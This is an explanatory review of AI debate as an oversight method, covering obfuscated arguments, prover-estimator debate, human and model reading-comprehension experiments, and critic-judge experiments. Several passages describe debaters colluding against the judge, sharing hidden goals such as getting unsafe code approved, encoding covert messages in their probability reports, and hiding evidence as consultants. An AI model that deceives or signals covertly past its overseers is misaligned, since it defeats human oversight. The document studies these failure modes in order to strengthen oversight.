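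Each claim now has a 99.9% chance of being true. An honest Bob has to admit this and can only add that one of the claims must be wrong. But if Alice is honest instead and all 1,024 of her claims are true, a dishonest Bob can say the same thing.

The judge cannot tell the obfuscated argument from the honest one by sampling claims. Suppose she initially thinks the two equally likely, then checks 100 claims at random and finds no mistake. This would happen 90% of the time with the obfuscated argument and always with the honest one, so her estimate of the chance of obfuscation should fall only from 50% to 47%. To get it down to 10%, she would have to check about 910 of the 1,024 claims without finding a mistake, and a judge who can check that many has little need for a debate.

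The judge can't solve the problem with a general rule either. If she accepts every argument in which nobody has shown a flaw, Alice can win with obfuscated arguments. If she rejects every long argument that Bob doubts, he can defeat any long, correct proof by expressing doubt.

Honest arguments are often long, because experts know things they cannot justify briefly to a layperson. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics problems, they had about 30 steps with less than half the argument finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. They also believe they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

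Bob can sometimes persuade the judge that Alice's argument is suspicious even when he cannot identify the flaw. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes. A computer can quickly establish that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano expect that he would still win by explaining that factoring is so hard that his failure to find the flaw means little. In physics, however, his suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and he cannot break that experience down into steps for the judge to check.

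Another option is for the debaters to write out the whole argument for a checker to go through, as in doubly-efficient debate. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the debates described so far, Bob has to point to a flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

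1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her case down into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. She breaks this sub-claim down in turn, and Bob estimates its parts. In the last round human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

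Alice wins points from Bob by predicting the direction of his errors. Suppose he gave a sub-claim 60%, but his estimates for its parts imply 80%. If Alice said 60% was too low, she gains 0.2 points on average, multiplied by a weight for that round. If she said it was too high, she loses the same amount to him.

Bob can now beat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives her answer a 0% chance of being true and each sub-claim a 90% chance. These probabilities are consistent because he also says that exactly one of the ten is false. If Alice picks a sub-claim at random, says that 90% is too low, and a person then judges it, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so her average gain is zero.

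An honest Alice does better because she receives a small initial reward to the extent that Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob could try to deny her this reward by giving a correct answer a low probability. He would then have to keep underrating true sub-claims until a person judged one of them, or contradict himself sooner by returning to accurate estimates. Each round carries more weight than the last, so his loss when she catches him outweighs all his earlier gains.

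This protection for honest arguments depends on stability. Suppose Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors can change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. An error of 1/4 per favourable study can therefore overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4. In a proof where ten sub-claims must all be true, an error of 1/10 per sub-claim is enough, because one of the ten could fail every time, so ρ is 10.

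With *d* rounds of breaking claims down, an honest Alice who can answer all her own sub-claims can guarantee herself an average reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1).

If Alice answers only a share *s* of the questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that holds her average to *s* times this amount, plus a small error. She therefore does best by answering correctly. The second result does not need stability, so Bob can resist false arguments of any kind. However, an honest Alice will lose if she can find only unstable arguments.

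Stability also determines how many debates training needs. If Bob guessed where a single flaw was, in a debate with three rounds and ten sub-claims per round, he would find it in one debate out of 1,000. In prover-estimator debate, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ³ debates, which is 64 when ρ is 4. When ρ is 10, as in the proof, this is 1,000, so the new rules require as many debates as guessing.

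Other parts of the result are far from practical. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. This growth is a problem because an argument becomes stable by resting on many pieces of evidence. The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, and constructing that strategy requires the correct answers, which nobody would have. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 revision.

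Barnes did not think the result settled her original problem. Commenting on the post that announced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she praised the technical work but said it should not much change people's minds about obfuscated arguments. A judge can always protect herself by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes wanted a method that would not also exclude honest arguments that look the same. She did not believe the protocol could handle her earlier examples.

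Her objection seems right for long chains of reasoning, where every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves suggest that software check mathematical sub-claims and that prover-estimator debate handle conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which was written with this protocol in mind, requires honesty to be the best strategy even for debaters with realistic computing power. The protocol at least offers a way to meet that requirement for conclusions that rest on uncertain evidence.

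The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a language model with about one billion parameters for both roles and had the two debate answers to questions about long texts. Much stronger models stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with the estimator updated every round and the prover every fifth, because the theory requires the estimator to adapt to the prover. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing, rather than becoming truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. They say the small scale does not fully explain the failure, but results from models this small are weak evidence for that claim. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan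 and Hou also trained it to match the stronger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory it learns by playing against the prover for points.

### An opponent that does not notice

With an obfuscated argument, Bob at least knows that something is wrong. But if he knows no more than the judge, he may have nothing useful to tell her. *When does debate help a weak judge?* therefore recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, before using debate to reward models on a new kind of task.

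An opponent who knows the right answer may also fail to expose a false claim. The OpenAI team ran into this with a question about how a slinky, a loose toy spring, behaves. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues do not expect debate to work on such questions, since a debater who can only report what happens gives the judge no reasoning to check.

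Irving, replying to a question about prover-estimator debate, accepted that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Designers try to keep Bob from falling behind by making both debaters copies of the same model. A reader of the 2019 work pointed out that Bob can still fall behind, because each copy may spend its effort on its own side of the case and so fail to learn what the other has worked out.

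Copies of the same model are also likely to share mistakes. If the model has learned that a harmful drug is safe, Alice will sincerely say so and Bob will see nothing to object to. Under the 2019 rules, the judge would then accept the claim, because the judge must assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and accept whatever both agree on. Barnes and colleagues justify this by saying that the rules only need to make honesty the winning strategy, so it does not matter what the judge does when both debaters lie. This does not address the case where both debaters are honest but wrong. Pairing different models would probably make shared mistakes rarer, but one model might be much stronger than the other.

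### Debaters that cooperate

Bob might also notice a false claim and keep quiet. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes in its simple form of debate that both debaters will faithfully oppose each other, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

Zero-sum rewards discourage a debater from staying silent about an opponent's false claim. Suppose Bob would win 90% of the time by exposing Alice's false claim and 40% of the time by ignoring it. Staying silent lowers his chance of winning by 50 percentage points, and Alice cannot compensate him within the debate because anything he gains comes from her. They could agree to take turns lying in different debates, but either could then do better by breaking the agreement.

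This protection disappears if both debaters receive a reward whenever the judge accepts an answer they agree on. Bob may then gain more by endorsing a false answer than by attacking it. The protection also fails if training has given both debaters a common goal that outweighs winning, such as getting a particular piece of unsafe code approved. Copies of one model would probably share such a goal.

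Alice can pursue a hidden aim without making a false claim that Bob could expose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate, where Alice's probabilities only have to be close to the human answers. She can use this margin to send a message. For example, she could report every probability slightly too high to signal "yes" to a question that is not under debate, or slightly too low to signal "no".

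Each report reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Bob would lose if he challenged any single report, since each is accurate enough to pass, and the final verdict may still be correct. Holland and colleagues propose letting him challenge errors that persist over several rounds. This limits how much Alice can signal, but only for the kind of signalling they studied, and it gives the judge more work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a similar risk among the open problems of prover-estimator debate, where Alice could hide information in her choice of sub-claims.

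## Does an opponent help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

In a series of reading-comprehension experiments, an opponent helped judges who could not read the text, but not judges who could. The experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are fiction, a judge who has not read one cannot answer from general knowledge. Readers with unlimited time agree on the right answers, so researchers can count the judge's mistakes. For each question they keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and each debater defends one of the two.

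### Judges who could open the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for the answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, which is harder to argue for. The published collection has 2,944 arguments, enough for 1,472 debates.

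The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds per question and could open the whole story. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes also the excerpts chosen by both sides, and sometimes the arguments as well. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story.

In about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time when they had only the story, 73.3% when they also had the excerpts, and 71.7% when they had the excerpts and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, so adding the excerpts helped but adding the arguments did not. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

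The writers had not seen each other's arguments and so had not rebutted them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). One question is about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. In both answers, the ship wants to deliver them unharmed, but the wrong answer adds that bounty hunters are waiting for them. Its defender cites the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that bounty hunters typically insist on unharmed delivery. The writer rebutting this points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's explanation that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

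This time the 16 judges were the better-performing half of a trial group, and they had five minutes for each judgment. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, chose the wrong one 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and the excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments to make abstaining more attractive, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14% with or without arguments.

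Bad writing does not seem to explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and both averaged above 7 out of 10. They also found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they attacked.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its student debating team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters after every round and decided when to stop. To discourage her from asking for quotations until she had seen most of the story, the researchers scored her by

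log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who says "50%" at the outset scores −1. One who is already 90% sure should continue if she expects another round to make her 92% sure.

Judges got 84% of 154 debates right, against 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in 25. The team introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of judges differed, and after adjusting for this, the gap was only just statistically significant. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges facing a consultant would have scored better on average by always answering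 50%.

One story, "The Cool War", shows where the difference came from. A Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm, and the question is why. The wrong answer is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. A good quotation supports it: Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. During the sale he pockets one of their invoices, and later leaves it in a stolen car so that the authorities will blame them.

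In the debate on this question, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer after the opening arguments. The honest debater then quoted the passage in which Pashkov plants the invoice, and after three rounds the judge was 99% confident in the right answer. In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and quoted the theft of the invoice, but never the passage in which Pashkov plants it. When the judge asked what evidence might support the other answer, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but said the case for that answer would be hard to make. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

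The judges in this experiment rarely began with a strong opinion about which answer was correct. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Carro and colleagues later studied judges who began with mistaken beliefs.

### Language models as debaters

Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then a leading model, as the debater. The opponent made no difference. Human judges got 78% of 87 debates right and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as the human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. An opponent also has little to add if judges can already see through false arguments, and they usually saw through GPT-4's. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

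Khan and colleagues got a different result with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, in early 2024. They had it write 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which had not read the story, picked the most persuasive one. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 88% for debates and 78% for consultants mentioned earlier come from these verdicts, while the 60% for judges without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

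An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between AI judges' unaided score and that level, and human judges came closer to it. In earlier tests, people who had read the text scored 89% on the hard QuALITY questions, but Khan and colleagues chose questions on which readers agreed, so they would expect readers to score higher on those.

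Khan and colleagues tested whether better debaters help the honest side more than the liar. They held a tournament between 20 AI debaters, built from four models with varying amounts of selection and revision, and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, an AI judge was more accurate if the debater was highly rated. Human judges also did worse with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

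By contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness improved the consultants' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones, and there was no opponent to rebut them.

These results are encouraging, but the models may have been unusually easy to catch. Khan and colleagues found that a model defending a wrong answer would often concede, because its earlier training had encouraged honesty. They chose questions and instructions that made this rarer, and they leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models. Picking the best of 16 drafts also optimises for winning much less strongly than training a model to win.

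Khan and colleagues also tested whether the judge needs to ask questions. Human judges were as accurate when they read a finished transcript as when they could comment after each round, and AI judges did worse when they took part. This surprised the researchers, since a judge who can say what puzzles her should get more useful answers. In consultancy, the judge's questions were the only way to bring out missing evidence, and they often didn't work. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had been unable to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

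### Why did the later experiments find a benefit?

| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge could read | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | The story, for 90 seconds | 68.0% with the story; 73.3% with excerpts added | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | The story, for five minutes per judgment | 74.8% with the story and excerpts | 72.2% |
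| Michael and colleagues | People | Only what the debaters revealed | 74% with a consultant | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Only what the debaters revealed | 80% with a consultant | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Only what the debaters revealed | 60% alone; 78% with a consultant | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Only what the debaters revealed | 48% alone; 54% with a consultant | 76% |

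(The figures for one turn cover the questions whose wrong answer tempted both kinds of reader. Those for two turns count an abstention as not correct and come from the rounds in which judges had little reason to abstain.)

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and the 2022 experiments did not. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater had to expect a reply to any lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not skim the story, while the earlier judges could and may have learned more from it than from the arguments.

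The questions are an unlikely explanation, since Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well without them. The number of rounds probably matters less than Michael and colleagues supposed, at least for AI judges. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and their AI judges were most accurate after one or two. That leaves the hidden story as the most plausible reason, though this is unproven because the researchers never showed the same debate to one group of judges with the story and another without it.

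The comparison changed as well. In the 2022 experiments, judges who saw no arguments usually still had excerpts chosen by both sides, so the experiments measured what arguments add once both sides have supplied their evidence. The later experiments usually compared debate with a single consultant, so adding an opponent added both a second argument and a second selection of evidence. Compared with the story alone, the one-turn debates also show a gain, from 68.0% to 71.7%, but the excerpts can account for all of it. The 2022 and 2024 results are therefore less contradictory than they look.

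### What a verified quotation leaves to the opponent

Without a way to check quotations, the judge could not tell if a debater defending a wrong answer had invented a different story in which that answer is right. Khan and colleagues prevent this with a simple program that compares each quotation a debater marks with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels exact matches as verified and all other marked quotations as unverified. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations, although AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

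The program does one small part of the judge's work by checking that the quoted words occur in the story. It cannot determine whether the character who speaks them is lying, or whether a later scene changes their meaning. Because it ignores punctuation, it would also accept a question quoted as a statement. In "The Cool War", Pashkov's line about the United States really appears in the story, so the program would verify it, but only a second passage shows why the line is misleading about his motives.

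The opponent, which has read the whole story, has to find that second passage. Its incentive to win also protects the judge against claims that the story contains no evidence for the other answer. A program cannot confirm such a claim by checking a quotation. Michael and colleagues' participants found that a dishonest consultant could make this claim to the judge. In a debate the claim is risky, because the opponent needs only one passage to refute it.

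The judge still has to decide what the two passages mean together. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, the dispute continued until one small claim was left, but here the judge weighs the whole exchange. She can fail even when the evidence is in front of her. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, she had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other, though a debate can appear in both figures. Even when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

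Khan and colleagues' human judges were more cautious. If every verdict on an ordinary debate in which the judge was less than 75% confident were discarded, 65% of the questions would remain, and 94% of the verdicts on them would be correct. A developer could train on only the confident verdicts, but would get no signal on the other 35% of questions.

Honest debaters also fail to find the right passage. The most common problem in the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong was that the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly, which happened in 67% of them. Often the story contained a line that would have proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater did not use it. In 26% of the debates they got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Stronger models would probably choose poor quotations less often, but they may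 not be able to fix the second problem, because some conclusions depend on the tone of a whole story or on something that never happens in it.

### Is the opponent only passing on evidence?

Elasky and colleagues warn that the opponent may help only by retrieving passages. If so, its attacks on false claims contribute nothing, and it would not help a judge who already has all the evidence.

Much of the data fits this explanation. In the 2022 experiments, where judges could open the story, excerpts raised accuracy and arguments did not. Ninety seconds is enough to read perhaps a tenth of a 5,000-word story, so judges mainly used the excerpts to find where to look. Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by limiting some debaters to quotations and others to arguments. AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations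 made judges less accurate because it helped the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. The pattern was the same in consultancy.

The finding that extra rounds did not help AI judges supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues' debaters write their first arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's, so rebuttals begin only in the second round. If rebuttals were what exposed the lies, the judge should have become more accurate from that round on.

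But the amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more new text per round (402 characters) than the two debaters together (362). By the end, consultants had revealed 5.8% of the story on average, and the two debaters 3.5%. Yet judges were right more often in the debates. They were more likely to have seen the relevant passages, because each side had a debater who wanted the judge to see them.

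When the question is about a hidden text, quoting the missing passage often exposes the false claim, as it did when the honest debater quoted from "The Cool War". The objection is therefore right about what these experiments demonstrate, but the benefit is still real. An opponent can stop a debater from leaving out inconvenient evidence, which would be valuable wherever an AI system has read far more than its supervisor has time to read. The experiments show much less about whether an opponent can expose bad reasoning from evidence that everyone can see.

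An opponent may also improve the debaters' cases without replying to them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads the cases of two consultants. When each speaker has only one turn, nobody rebuts anyone and the two formats look identical to the judge. They differ only in that debaters are trained to beat an opponent and consultants are not. Judges were equally accurate with both before training, but more accurate with the debaters afterwards. Extra evidence from a second speaker cannot explain this, because both formats have two speakers. The debaters may still have learned to choose better evidence, so the result does not show that they learned to expose lies.

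Khan and colleagues also tested debate with judges who had the same information as the debaters. They gave a GPT-4 judge arguments from GPT-4 debaters on ten standard sets of questions, and on nine of them the judge did worse than GPT-4 did without a debate. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not improve with GPT-4 debaters either. They suspected that Claude 2 could not reason well enough to use the arguments, and recommended repeating the test with the next generation of models. Elasky and colleagues have since done so.

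## Does a critic help a judge who can see the same material?

A critic can help a judge who sees the same material, but so far it has reliably done so only when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the two are about equally good at this, the judge gains little or nothing.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 128 questions from each of nine collections. Each question had two possible answers, and each copy defended one of them for three rounds. For three collections, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could, as in the reading experiments. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

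When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone. On the five text-only collections with shared evidence, GPT-3.5 improved by a margin that chance alone would produce about 4 times in 100, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse, probably because it was too weak to learn anything from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, as GPT-4 had when Khan and colleagues used it as both judge and debater.

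Debate beat consultancy on these collections, but the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen. With no opponent, judges believed the model about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent arguing for the other answer, they caught far more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers. On the tasks with shared evidence, these effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while the weaker judges were less accurate with an opponent.

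Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict either made no difference or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who reason for themselves ignore better reasoning from the debaters. They also point out that developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, so training in judging might help.

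### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models and let both sides choose their position. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

The tasks were 976 problems from programming competitions and the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In an ARC puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

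The table shows macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's post about the work.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Judge alone | With a consultant | With the critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
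| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

On the first three pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. On the last two pairs, debate had no detectable advantage. The experiment could have missed a small gain, but Elasky and colleagues consider a gain of more than 3 to 5 points unlikely.

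The judge alone is still the more direct comparison, even though the consultant here defends its own solution instead of being forced to lie. Adding only the critic's opening raised the judge's score by 14 to 18.5 points on the first three pairs.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

On the three pairs that gained, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers after a debate than after a consultancy, a drop of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. It rejected right answers about as often after either. Elasky and colleagues describe the drop as a fall in the false positive rate, which normally means the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, but their other figures fit better if it is a share of all answers.

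For the larger Qwen pair, about 737 of every 1,000 programs are right and 263 are wrong. The judge accepts 864 of the 1,000 after a consultancy and 790 after a debate. It accepts about as many right programs in both cases, so nearly all of the 74 it accepts only after a consultancy are wrong. Debate therefore stops the judge from accepting more than a quarter of the wrong programs. This effect is much larger than it looks when stated as "7.3 points".

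The critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as a puzzle cell that breaks the rule. A consultant's explanation makes the judge more likely to accept the solution, whether or not it is right.

A critic can also make a judge less suspicious. Working alone, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct puzzle solutions. After reading the critic's opening, it accepted correct solutions 33.3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often. The critic can help in this way only if it is free to agree that a solution is correct. The other two judges accepted too many wrong solutions when working alone. Reading the critic's opening lowered their acceptance of wrong solutions by 20.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 35.0 points for the larger Qwen judge.

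The critic contributes more than extra text or computing. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the two Qwen pairs by giving the judge two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own program. The second consultant gave the judge another argument but did not check the first one. For the larger pair, macro-F1 rose from 69.5 to 71.7, which could easily be chance. For the smaller pair, it fell from 69.4 to 63.8.

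The later speeches rarely changed the judge's verdict on the pairs that gained. The judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the critic's opening. One solution, one critique and one verdict would therefore have been enough, with less compute. The later speeches might still be useful in training.

### When is a critic useful?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must classify answers as right or wrong better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the criticism instead of summarising it.

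In the three pairs where the judge gained from a critic, the critic met the condition of being better than the judge at checking answers. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. Two more obvious measures don't predict which judges gain. The first is whether a debater is better at checking answers than at producing them. All the debaters were, solving 60% to 74% of the problems and classifying 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, but that doesn't help a judge who is just as good at checking. The second is whether a debater solves more problems than its judge. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more than its judge, the gpt-oss debater 8.7 and the smaller Qwen debater 13.2, but only the larger Qwen debater's judge gained from a critic.

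Elasky and colleagues examined the judges' written reasoning in cases where the verdict was right, to see whether the judges did any checking. The table shows how often the judge worked something out for itself.

| Debater | Judge alone | With a consultant | With the critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
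| Qwen3.5-122B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

These rates come from samples, so they could be off by 10 to 13 points. Most of the drops in the last two rows are far larger, but the smaller Qwen judge's drop from 67% with a consultant to 53% in a full debate is only just outside this margin. The two judges that gained nothing often stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and reported what the critic had said.

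### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

The evidence for the condition on the judge is weaker than it looks in the table. The critics' lack of any advantage can explain both failures, since a judge gains nothing by copying a critic no better than itself. Testing whether checking also matters would require a pair with a clearly better critic and a judge that only summarises, and none of the five pairs has both.

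The judges that gained also seem to have relied on the critic's opinion. After seeing the critic, they scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, as they would have if they had copied it. A judge that checked carefully should sometimes beat the critic by spotting its mistakes. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. This was the largest fall of the three pairs measured, even though this judge almost always showed its own working. Part of the fall must come from the questions, since those that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. Still, *When does debate help a weak judge?* concedes that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

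A judge who copies a good critic labels answers well. Copying becomes dangerous if the critic is dishonest or has learned to exploit the judge, because the judge then no longer protects anyone. Checking the critic would matter most in that situation, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

The judge and critic in every pair also come from the same model family. A commenter on the post suggested that this could help the judge follow the critic's reasoning, but that both might miss the same errors. The authors thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

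### A better judge needs the critic less

Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pair's programs and debates but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. They also tried simpler instructions with both judges.

| Judge | Instructions | Judge alone | With the critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 84.7 |
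| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 84.6 |

The judge's score with a critic barely varies, so the gain from adding a critic depends almost entirely on how well the judge does alone. A critic that is the same model as the judge still adds about 5 points, perhaps because a second reading catches some errors. But with the stronger judge and simpler instructions, full debate was no longer significantly better than consultancy.

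To make the judge careful, the original instructions told it to work through an example, distrust the proposer's defence and reject a program only if it found an input on which the program fails. In some debates, though, the smaller judge invented a failing input, made arithmetic mistakes while tracing it, and overruled a proposer and critic who agreed that the program was correct. The instructions therefore made the judge alone perform worse than it could have and exaggerated the critic's benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat the 7-point gain over consultancy as the safer estimate for this pair. Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, however, partly because it stopped formatting its verdicts properly. The team did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions.

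Another doubt is that macro-F1 can favor a judge merely for accepting and rejecting answers in more equal numbers. If half of all answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 40. A reader commenting on the post worried that debate might look better only because its judges accepted fewer answers. The authors replied that random verdicts at the observed acceptance rates would produce a difference of about 1 point on the larger Qwen pair, compared with the 14 they found. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points on that pair and by about 11 on each of the puzzle pairs.

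### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

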